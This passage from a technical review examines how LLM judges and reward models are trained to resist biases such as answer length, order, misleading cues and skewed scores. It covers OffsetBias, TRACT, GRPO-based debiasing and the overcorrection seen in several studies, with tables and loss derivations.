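| 13 billion | 83.0 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
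| 33 billion | 87.9 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Consistency rose by 1 to 3.5 points, while agreement with GPT-4 fell by 1 to 2.6. The paper doesn't test swapping alone at this scale, so the fall may come from training on two formats. Agreement with GPT-4 is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 86% of pairs.

### Attractive but wrong answers

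If the better answers in the training data are usually longer, they are still longer after their order is swapped, so swapping can't break the link between length and quality. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in common preference datasets, where GPT-4 had written many of the preferred answers. They tried to offset it with examples in which the more attractive answer is wrong.

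Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for particular errors worked better. In one method, GPT-4 rewrites an instruction so that it looks similar but asks for something else. A weaker model answers the original instruction and GPT-4 answers the altered one, which produces a plain correct answer and a polished one that is off topic. In the other method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded every example that two existing judges both got right. They added the remaining 8,504 examples to 268,000 ordinary preference examples and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the combined set.

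They tested the judge on EvalBiasBench, their own set of 80 cases covering six biases, on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of attractive answers that fail to follow the instruction, and on human preferences from MT-Bench. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test | Untuned model | Ordinary judge data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench, all cases | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |
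| – wrong answer is longer | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| – wrong answer invents missing material | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
| – wrong answer follows a request inside the text | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 44.8 | 63.7 | 76.3 |
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.9 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary judge data improved the overall result but made two biases worse. For example, when a user asked for a summary but forgot to attach the text, the judge became more likely to prefer a response that summarized an imaginary text over one that asked for the real text. The exact figures are uncertain because each of these categories has only 12 or 13 cases, though the judge saw each case with the responses in both orders.

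Some of the gain from OffsetBias comes from training examples that resemble the test. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.8% on one part of LLMBar, where the wrong answers were made in nearly the same way as the off-topic examples in OffsetBias. When Park and colleagues left those examples out of training, accuracy on LLMBar as a whole fell from 81.4% to 67.2% but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks they used for this test. Leaving out the answers with deliberate flaws lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the benefit of these examples is more general.

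The judge may also have learned a new shortcut, rejecting answers that sound like GPT-4, because GPT-4 wrote 88% of the wrong answers in OffsetBias while various models wrote the right ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. They also warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend adding it to other data rather than using it alone. They did not study how judges grade single answers.

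### Answers to a neighbouring instruction

Also in 2024, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, found an easier way to get attractive wrong answers, which required no new writing or labeling. (The same two lead authors later worked on JudgeBiasBench.) They took an instruction from JudgeLM's data and used a text-similarity model to find another that was close to it but clearly different. The good answer to the second instruction then served as a wrong answer to the first, since it was fluent and complete but answered the wrong question. In the most accurate version, they also selected wrong answers that resembled the right answer. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on these pairs of right and wrong answers together with ordinary pairs.

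The results on LLMBar, in percent, were:

| Part of LLMBar | Ordinary tuning | With contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Wrong answer fits a similar instruction from a dataset | 25.0 | 65.7 |
| Wrong answer fits a similar instruction by GPT-4 | 23.9 | 72.8 |
| Hand-written pairs | 29.4 | 39.1 |
| Wrong answer written directly by GPT-4 | 48.9 | 39.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 25% means the attractive answer usually misled the judge. Training corrected this where the wrong answers resembled those in the training data. The judge still did worse than guessing on the hand-written pairs, and its accuracy fell by almost ten points on wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote directly. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's answers have a recognisable style that their retrieved answers lacked.

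They also argue that a judge shouldn't ignore surface quality completely, because people value fluency and detail. They illustrate this with a calibration method that subtracts an estimate of surface quality from the judge's score. Subtracting some of it raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs without affecting the natural ones, but subtracting too much lowered accuracy on both. Training a judge only on attractive wrong answers could overcorrect in the same way.

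### How fine-tuned judges did on a later benchmark

JudgeBiasBench, described earlier, independently tests several fine-tuned judges. Like JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Selene-Mini are open models that their developers tuned for evaluation. The table gives accuracy before and after Zhou and colleagues added a cue favouring the wrong answer, and the BSR, all in percent. For the first three judges, the accuracy with the cue is calculated from the published counts of changed verdicts.

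| Judge | Tuned as a judge? | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B | Yes | 66.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |
| Auto-J-13B | Yes | 65.6 | 44.5 | 38.5 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Yes | 53.4 | 42.7 | 31.6 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | Yes | 75.2 | 60.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 71.2 | 56.9 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |

With the cue present, the three older specialist judges did worse than chance. Concrete-looking detail made 75% of Auto-J's correct verdicts and 69% of Prometheus's wrong, compared with 16% of Qwen2.5's. Despite its swap training, JudgeLM was about as sensitive to answer order as Qwen2.5. After Zhou and colleagues swapped the answers, JudgeLM misjudged 31.5% of the pairs it had previously judged correctly, compared with 30.0% for Qwen2.5. But JudgeLM was right only about half the time before the swap, so many of those changes could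 be noise.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the older judges also started from older models. JudgeLM was built on Vicuna, Auto-J on an early Llama model and Prometheus on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The benchmark doesn't test these starting models, which may have been even more biased than the judges. Vicuna, at least, was less usable before it was tuned as a judge. Its 13-billion-parameter version failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's own test.

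Selene-Mini is the only fine-tuned generative judge in the table listed alongside the model it was fine-tuned from, Llama-3.1-8B. It was more accurate than Llama, and its BSR was nearly eight points lower. However, the cue reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount, 14.4 points for Selene-Mini and 14.3 for Llama. Selene-Mini changed fewer verdicts from right to wrong, but also fewer from wrong to right, which BSR does not count.

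#### Tuning on the biases in the test

These judges' training data didn't target most of the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench. Zhou and colleagues built data that targets them. They had GPT-4o write plausible but wrong answers that prominently displayed a cue, such as a citation or confident wording, and then check that the original good answer was still better.

Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of these examples hardly helped a generative judge. After training on 100 examples of each bias, with reasoning written by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B's BSR went from 26.9% to 26.4%, and its accuracy with the cue present fell from 61.4% to 60.8%. This is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general, because the researchers used it only to prepare the judge for reinforcement learning.

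The results for reward models are more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hinge loss, which requires the better answer to outscore the worse one by a set margin. Ordinary preference data gave a BSR of 33.3%, adding OffsetBias lowered it to 29.6%, and using the targeted data lowered it to 14.4%. OffsetBias lowered the BSR of Llama-3.1-8B by a similar amount, from 31.2% to 27.7%. For a generative Qwen judge, OffsetBias gave a BSR of 20.5%, almost the same as reinforcement learning on ordinary data.

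So supervised training can greatly reduce judgment bias if the examples cover the cues that matter. But the targeted data cover the same list of biases as the test, so the 14.4% may not carry over to other biases. The reward model trained on these data was also slightly more accurate with the misleading cue (77.7%) than without it (75.9%). If the rewriting left quality unchanged, an unbiased judge would do equally well on both sets, so the increase suggests that the model had begun to treat the cue itself as a sign of a bad answer.

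### Why cross-entropy suits scores badly

Better examples don't change the standard loss, which, as noted earlier, ignores the distance between a wrong score and the right one. If the gold score is 4 and the judge puts half its probability on 4, the other half could be on 5 or on 1:

| Judge's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error of expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 4, half on 5 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
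| Half on 4, half on 1 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Cross-entropy is $-\log p(4)$, which is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ in both cases. The squared error is nine times as large in the second case. The same ratio appears in the training signal. If $\hat{y}$ is the expected score, $y^*$ the gold score and $l_k$ the logit of score $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial (\hat{y} - y^*)^2}{\partial l_k} = 2(\hat{y} - y^*)\, p(k)\,(k - \hat{y}).$$

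In the example, this pushes the logit of the wrong score down by 0.25 if that score is 5 and by 2.25 if it is 1. Cross-entropy pushes it down by 0.5 in both cases.

Regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, trains the model on the squared error instead. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, give its loss as

$$\ell_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(\sum_y y\, p(y \mid x) - y^*\Big)^2.$$

The judge scores new texts with the same probability-weighted mean, so training directly improves the score the user sees.

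The squared error can also be zero when the judge gives the correct score no probability. If the gold score is 4, for example, a judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 has zero loss. Users who read the mean get the correct score, but those who take the most likely digit do not. RAFT trains only the score, so its loss has no term for written reasoning.

### Adding reasoning to the regression loss

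TRACT, the method that Chiang and colleagues propose, combines RAFT with written reasoning. For a text $x$, reasoning $s$ and gold score $y^*$, it minimises

$$\lambda\,(\hat{y}(x,s) - y^*)^2 - \log p(s, y^* \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}(x,s)$ is the expected score after the judge has read the text and the reasoning, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared error. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on both the reasoning and the score. Training has two stages:

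1. The original model learns from GPT-4's reasoning and scores.
2. This first judge writes its own reasoning for every training text. Chiang and colleagues discard its scores and attach the gold scores to its reasoning. They then go back to the original model and train it on the new examples with the same loss.

The final judge grades a text by writing its reasoning and then a fixed phrase that introduces the score. Its grade is the mean of the five digits that could come next, weighted by their probabilities.

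The second stage is needed because a judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning must later rely on its own. On the training texts, the first judge's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 whether the final judge used the training reasoning or its own.

Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Feedback Collection, a set of about 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had written and scored from 1 to 5. They tested it on four benchmarks. The average Pearson correlations with the gold scores were:

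| Loss | Reasoning in training data | How the judge's score is read | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Decoded digit | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Decoded digit | 0.557 |
| RAFT | None | Mean | 0.623 |
| Combined, first stage only | GPT-4's | Mean | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | First judge's | Decoded digit | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | First judge's | Mean | 0.617 |
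| TRACT | First judge's | Mean | 0.650 |

TRACT also did better than Prometheus-2-7B (0.591), which was built from the same Mistral model and trained on additional data. For Llama-3.1-8B, TRACT raised the average correlation by 0.100 over standard fine-tuning with reasoning.

In the last three rows, reading the mean instead of the decoded digit raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617, and the new loss raised it further to 0.650. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from reading the mean, which requires no regression loss. Reading the mean doesn't always help this much. In *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it raised the correlation for Prometheus-2-7B by only 0.016.

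In one variant, Chiang and colleagues trained a judge with cross-entropy and then continued with the squared error alone. The judge often failed to finish its reasoning or left out the fixed phrase that introduces the score, because the loss rewarded better scores but no longer trained the judge to preserve the rest of its text. Using both terms together avoided this, and the combined loss did better than standard fine-tuning for most values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 10.

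#### Results on newer models

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training on Mistral and on two Qwen3 models. Their version of RAFT includes GPT-4's reasoning, which makes it similar to the first stage of TRACT. On Mistral, the average correlation was 0.556 with RAFT and 0.632 with TRACT, close to the original result. On Qwen3-8B, RAFT raised the average correlation from 0.437 to 0.619, and TRACT added only 0.012. On Vicuna Bench, one of the four benchmarks, TRACT's correlation was 0.505, below RAFT's 0.599.

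For the larger Qwen3-32B, most of the benefit was on data like the training set. RAFT raised its rank correlation from 0.708 to 0.865 on Feedback Bench, the official test set for Feedback Collection. Its average on the other three benchmarks stayed at 0.55, because a large gain on MT-Bench offset losses on FLASK and Vicuna Bench. A team with a strong general model may therefore gain little from this training if its texts and rubrics differ from the training data.

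### Do better expected scores mean less numerical bias?

These correlations don't show whether the judge still favours one score. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation, but multiplying its scores by a positive number and adding a constant leaves that correlation unchanged. A judge whose expected scores all lie between 3.9 and 4.1 can therefore have the same correlation as one that uses the whole scale.

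The squared error does penalise such narrow scores if the texts really differ and the judge can tell. It doesn't require the judge's scores to be as varied as the gold scores, however. The best prediction under squared error is the average gold score of all texts that look the same to the judge, written $\mu(x)$. The variance of the gold scores then splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu(x)) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)].$$

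The judge's scores have only the first part, so they are less spread out than the gold scores whenever some uncertainty remains. For this ideal predictor, the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the gold scores equals the Pearson correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.65, the judge's scores would have 65% of the spread of the gold scores. If the judge could not distinguish the texts at all, it would give every text the average score in the training data.

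This clustering is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it can look like a preference for certain numbers. It also means the new loss doesn't remove the effect of skewed training data. If most gold scores are 4, the judge will give scores near 4 whenever it's unsure.

A judge trained perfectly with cross-entropy would reproduce the true probability of each score for each text, so its mean would also be $\mu(x)$. The regression loss can help only because real judges fall short of this. It penalises large numerical errors most, which could make a judge less likely to give a score it overuses when that score is far from the right one. It does less to correct a judge that answers 4 when the gold score is 5.

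The available measurements are consistent with a modest benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, the root mean squared error was 1.23 points for a base model with brief format training and 1.10 after TRACT, so the scores were closer to the gold scores in level, not only in ranking. But with an error of more than a point on what is mostly a five-point scale, the judge could still strongly prefer certain scores. The main results in *TRACT* and *REAL* don't include how often each judge gave each score, which is needed to tell whether numerical bias fell.

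Tuning a model for grading may at least change which score it favours. In tests by Asato and colleagues, Prometheus was the only judge trained specifically for grading, and the only one that didn't give mostly 3s to chatbot answers. But it also had a different starting model from most of the others, so something other than the tuning could explain the difference.

### Training data for scoring bias

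A more direct approach would be to train judges on the prompt changes that cause scoring bias. No published study seems to have done this, although one could easily have gone unnoticed among the many recent papers on judges. Li and colleagues varied the prompt to measure bias, as did Xu and colleagues, but neither group used the variations to train judges. In their audit of reversed scales, Kim and colleagues cite such measurements and the random-number correction. Feedback Collection comes closest among the training sets described here because it has about 1,000 rubrics, but it always asks for a score from 1 to 5.

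The data would be cheap to build, since one text with one gold score can produce many examples. Take a summary whose coherence matches the description "well ordered, with minor lapses", the second-best of five levels:

| Version of the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Levels listed from 1 up to 5 | 4 |
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 4 |
| Levels in a shuffled order | 4 |
| Letter grades from E to A | B |
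| Roman numerals from i to v | iv |
| Scale from 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Scale from 2 to 6 | 5 |
| Reversed numbering, with 1 as the best | 2 |

The quality of the summary is the same in every row, but the position and symbol of the correct option vary. The shuffled versions should use the balanced orders from Xu and colleagues to remove position as a clue. Some versions could also include a reference answer with a score attached, sometimes high and sometimes low, while the gold score stays the same. Others would have no reference, as in JudgeLM. Any written reasoning in the examples would need to match the labels, so an explanation for the letter-grade version can't end by recommending a 4.

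This data would work well with a regression loss. Let $\hat{y}_k$ be the judge's expected score under version $k$ of the prompt, converted back to the original scale, and let $\bar{y}$ be the average over $K$ versions. The average squared error is then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{y}_k - y^*)^2 = (\bar{y} - y^*)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{y}_k - \bar{y})^2.$$

The last term is the variance between prompts, which is the shift that the training should remove. If the gold score is 4 and a judge gives 3.5 under one order and 4.5 under another, its average is right, but its loss is 0.25, all from the shift. Training therefore needs no separate penalty for inconsistency. If the gold scores vary, the first term prevents the judge from becoming consistent by giving every text the same score.

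The calculation needs a list of the permitted answers and their numerical values for each version. *RELISH* (2026), which compares methods for predicting numbers with language models, follows the same principle when it uses RAFT, matching the candidate scores to each dataset's range (0 to 5 for one and 1 to 5 for another). Scales up to 100 are harder because a score can take more than one token. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting such scores to a range of 0 to 9 during training, but that would not teach the judge to handle a prompt that asks for a score out of 100.

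#### Balancing the gold scores

Varying the prompt would not be enough to remove numerical bias. Suppose 60% of the gold scores are 4 and the other four scores account for 10% each. If every example is also included with the scale reversed, each 4 becomes a 2 in the copy and each 2 becomes a 4, so both numbers are correct 35% of the time. Training then favours the digit 4 less, but the second-best quality level is still correct in 60% of cases, so the judge will learn to choose that level when it is unsure about a text, whatever the level's label.

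Removing this second preference requires about the same number of examples at each level of quality. A team could collect more texts at the rare levels or give the existing ones more weight in the loss. But a judge trained on equal numbers of good and bad texts will give too many low scores if it later grades mostly good work. The distribution calibration described earlier could adjust for this without further training, but the team would need to know roughly what scores to expect.

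#### Keeping the rubric relevant

A judge can also become stable by ignoring the rubric, so the training data should include rubric changes that change the correct score. For example, a fluent summary full of false statements might deserve a 5 under a rubric for fluency and a 1 under one for accuracy, and the training set should include both examples. Reversing the numbering also helps, because a judge can't choose between 4 and 2 without reading what the numbers mean.

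OffsetBias and the contrasting answers brought their largest gains on tests that resembled their training data, and the same could happen here. A judge might memorise how to handle letter grades and Roman numerals but still fail with labels such as "poor" and "excellent". Some labels, ranges and types of reordering should therefore be kept out of the training data and used to test whether the judge has learned to match a text to the descriptions.

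## Can reinforcement learning teach a judge to ignore irrelevant cues?

Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples of each bias hardly changed how often the cues in JudgeBiasBench misled Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhou and colleagues followed it with reinforcement learning, that rate fell by more than half. But in their tests the judge compared answers rather than scored them, and it may have learned to treat the cues as evidence against an answer instead of ignoring them.

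### Training data with misleading cues

The bias-aware data are the targeted examples from the last section. GPT-4o takes ordinary preference pairs and adds wrong responses that contain a prominent cue, leaving the better response unchanged. For biases that concern the context, such as majority opinion or answer order, Zhou and colleagues instead change the context as in the benchmark.

One instruction in the data is "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better response answers 4 in a spooky voice, while GPT-4o's confident wrong response claims that the answer is "undoubtedly" 666. Some responses that were meant to be worse than the original were actually better. When a user wrote "I want to argue with you", for example, the response with attractive formatting was a useful guide to debating. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check the examples and discarded the 11.9% in which it did not judge the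 original response to be better.

GPT-4o both generated and verified the examples, so the researchers repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of them. They take this as a sign that the choice of verifier matters little. But if the comparison covered all the generated examples, this is weak support, because a verifier that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-4o on 88.1%. A check of 100 retained examples by two human annotators is more reassuring. The better response was still better in 96% of them, and the intended cue was present in 87%, though in only 10 of the 14 examples meant to show concrete-looking detail.

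### How GRPO turns four verdicts into an update

After the small supervised stage, Zhou and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with 0.5 subtracted if the reply is badly formatted.

For each prompt the judge writes four verdicts, each with its own reasoning. Suppose the first two are right and the other two wrong, all in the correct format, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

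$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first two replies, including the reasoning, and lowers it for the other two. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas older methods train a second model to estimate it.

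The full objective limits the size of each step. If $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the current model divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $G$ is the number of replies, four in this case. Because of the clipping, there is nothing to gain from making a good reply more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely in one step. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

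If all four verdicts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing about correctness from that prompt. A judge that is right half the time produces both right and wrong verdicts in 87.5% of groups, but one that is misled by an invented citation 98% of the time does so in only 8%. Supervised training beforehand can help, partly because it makes correct verdicts more common at the start of reinforcement learning.

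The reward depends only on the verdict, not on the reasoning behind it. If two replies check a claim while the other two accept it because of the citation attached, training favours checking. But a reply that rejects the response just because it has a citation earns the same reward as one that finds the error.

### What each stage contributed

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method left out. Accuracy is measured on JudgeBiasBench without and with a cue that works against the better response, and all figures are percentages:

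| Training | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised start only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| Both, without bias-aware data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Both, with bias-aware data | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

GRPO produced nearly all of the improvement, and the initial supervised stage added about two points. With ordinary preference pairs, the two stages lowered BSR by 6.2 points, so some of the benefit comes from training the model to judge. Using bias-aware data lowered it by another 9.9 points.

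The details of the supervised start mattered less. BSR was the 10.8% in the table when the judge first learned from GPT-4o's reasoning, 12.1% when it learned from DeepSeek-R1's, 14.1% when it learned from Gemini-2.0-Flash's and 14.3% when it learned to give verdicts without reasoning. Dropping the penalty for bad format raised BSR to 13.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without the penalty the judge skips its reasoning and goes straight to a verdict. The paper reports only one run for each setting, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

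### Contrastive training for reward models

A reward model writes no reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues train it differently. Their contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, compares the better response with all the worse ones at once. If $s$ is the reward model's score, $r^+$ the better response, $r^-$ the original worse one and $\tilde{r}_i^-$ the wrong responses with cues, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(r^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\tilde{r}_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

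The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong responses. Suppose the better response scores 2.0, an ordinary wrong one 1.0 and an attractive wrong one 1.8. The three terms are then 54.6, 7.4 and 36.6, the better response's share of their sum is 55%, and the loss is 0.59. Training pushes down each wrong response's score in proportion to its share, so it pushes about five times as hard on the attractive one as on the ordinary one.

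The data again mattered more than the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the BSR was:

| Loss | Ordinary data | With bias-aware data |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.3 | 14.4 |
| InfoNCE | 30.4 | 12.2 |

A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B did even better, with a BSR of 9.3% after contrastive training, compared with 31.2% for the hinge loss on ordinary data.

### Is general judging preserved?

Zhou and colleagues write that the gain in robustness does not come at the cost of general judgment. They tested this on four benchmarks of response pairs, and counted a generative judge's verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Whether the claim holds depends on the comparison:

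| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Both stages, without bias-aware data | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Both stages, with bias-aware data | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

The judge trained with bias-aware data beats the untrained model on all four benchmarks, but this mostly shows that practice at judging makes a model a better judge. The same training without the bias-aware data does better still, by 0.7, 3.7, 0.9 and 2.5 points. This second comparison isolates the effect of the bias-aware data and suggests that including it slightly lowers scores.

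The cost is uncertain for any single benchmark. JudgeBench has about 350 pairs, so 3.7 points is a difference of 13 verdicts. All four differences point the same way, however, and larger amounts of bias-aware data make the pattern clearer. The judge in the table had one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried higher ratios:

| Bias-aware to ordinary pairs | BSR | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
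|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| 2 to 4 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 4 to 4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

Beyond the first step, adding more bias-aware data did not improve BSR, and agreement on RMB fell by another 7.5 points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and recommend using a limited amount of bias-aware data.

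Results for reward models were mixed. Adding bias-aware data to contrastive training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about three points on RewardBench and four on RM-Bench, but lowered it by four on JudgeBench and one on RMB.

### Signs of overcorrection

The judge trained with bias-aware data judged 72.1% of the original pairs correctly and 77.4% of the pairs with a misleading cue. This suggests that the judge, like the hinge-loss reward model in the last section, had learned to treat the cue as a sign of a wrong answer. Accuracy also rose with the cue for the contrastive reward models, from 75.5% to 80.5% for Qwen and from 77.2% to 83.7% for Llama.

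This conclusion is an inference from Zhou and colleagues' figures, and they don't draw it themselves. The training data make it plausible because GPT-4o put the cues only in wrong responses. A judge could therefore earn the full reward on those pairs by choosing whichever response lacked the conspicuous citation or overconfident tone.

The altered pairs may have been easier to judge than the originals, for two reasons. The rewriting may have made the worse responses worse, since an invented citation is a real fault. Filtering may also have made the altered pairs slightly easier, because Gemini-2.5-Pro removed many on which it disagreed with the human preference but did not check the original versions in the same way. Both effects would also have helped the judge trained without bias-aware data, yet its accuracy fell by 8.2 points when the cue was present. They might explain a small part of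 the 5.3-point rise, but not why accuracy rose instead of falling after training with bias-aware data.

By a rough count from the published figures, the cue turned about 350 of the trained judge's correct verdicts wrong and about 590 of its wrong verdicts correct. The cue therefore helped the judge on nearly half of the pairs it had misjudged without one.

BSR counts only the 350, so it can favour an overcorrected judge. The judge trained on two bias-aware pairs for every four ordinary ones was 76.0% accurate without the cue and 76.2% accurate with it, so the cue had almost no net effect on accuracy. Yet this judge had the highest BSR of the four judges trained on bias-aware data.

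Two of the twelve biases, gender and race, could reveal the problem within the benchmark. In these tests, the statement of identity comes before the better response. For training, according to the paper, GPT-4o wrote wrong responses that emphasised the same feature. A judge that learned to reject such responses should do worse on these two tests. The paper gives only overall BSR for its trained judges, so the average could hide the effect.

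A direct test would use each pair in four versions: with no cue, with the cue on the worse response, with it on the better one, and with it on both. A judge that is right 75% of the time without the cue should stay near 75% in the other three versions. A judge that favors the cue would be less accurate when the cue is on the worse response and more accurate when it is on the better one. An overcorrected judge would show the reverse, for example 80% accuracy with the cue on the worse response and 70% with it on the better one. The cues have to be irrelevant, so answers with genuine citations need a separate set.

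The test has to rely on verdicts, because a judge's explanation can omit a cue that influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges' verdicts changed when responses were labeled as coming from a human or a language model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025, but none of their written justifications mentioned the labels.

### Making a cue uninformative

One remedy for overcorrection is to make the cue point to the right answer as often as to the wrong one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* with a method called Epistemic Independence Training. They used a version of GRPO to train small models on two-option exam questions that included a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option A is better". The claim favoured the correct option in half of the questions. They measured how often a model kept its original answer after the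 claim appeared.

For Qwen3-4B, the share of unchanged answers was:

| Training | Claim favours the right option | Claim favours the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 63.6% |
| Claim always favours the wrong option | 71.2% | 84.2% |
| Claim favours each option half the time | 89.7% | 80.0% |

The middle row shows the clearest overcorrection in any of these studies. The model trained on data in which the majority was always wrong resisted false claims well, but it abandoned many of its answers when the majority agreed with them. Training on balanced data avoided nearly all of that damage and kept most of the resistance to false claims. For biases such as false authority, the bias-aware data of Zhou and colleagues resemble the one-sided data.

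The balance was not enough by itself. With balanced data and a reward for accuracy alone, the model was no more robust than before training. The improvement depended on an additional reward, which makes the total for a well-formatted answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim favours the right option | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Claim favours the wrong option | 1.6 | −0.4 |

A right answer earns 1.3 points more than a wrong one when the claim is true, but 2.0 points more when it is false. A model maximising this reward should choose the option that the majority supports only if it is at least $2.0/(2.0+1.3) = 61\%$ sure that the option is right. So the part of the method that made it work also biases the model slightly against the cue. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO example above, would cancel this bias when a group contains only these two outcomes, but the paper's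 formula subtracts the group average without dividing.

The lean seems to have done no harm. After training, Qwen3-4B answered 91.9% of questions correctly when the claim was true and 83.3% when it was false, so it still followed the majority a little. Wang and colleagues also gave it correct expert endorsements, which raised its accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 points after, so the model had not learned to reject authority altogether.

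The benefit of training carried over to some other cues but not to position. When a false claim came from an expert instead of a majority, the share of unchanged answers rose from 68.5% to 72.9% after training. When the right option came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%. The largest reported transfer, to irrelevant personal details, is hard to trust because the paper lists nearly the same four baseline figures for two different sets of questions.

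Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data gave uneven results. Accuracy without any cue rose from 77.0% to 82.0% for Qwen3-4B but fell from 84.3% to 52.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. In a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning, 89% of those by fine-tuned models said the model should think independently, but only 12% contained an actual calculation or logical check. After reinforcement learning, 91% contained one. This fits the idea that supervised training can teach a model to talk about thinking independently without doing it. Wang and colleagues point out that the two methods also differed in other ways. Both were tested on multiple-choice questions, not on grading open-ended text.

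### Rewarding agreement across answer orders

That training failed to reduce position bias, which needs its own reward. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. Under their consistency reward, the judge gets 1 only if it chooses the better response both times. A judge that always picks the first response would receive half the maximum from an ordinary reward but nothing from this one.

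They tested the judges on a benchmark of pairs whose correct answers can be checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Judge that compares two responses | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Trained on one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 |
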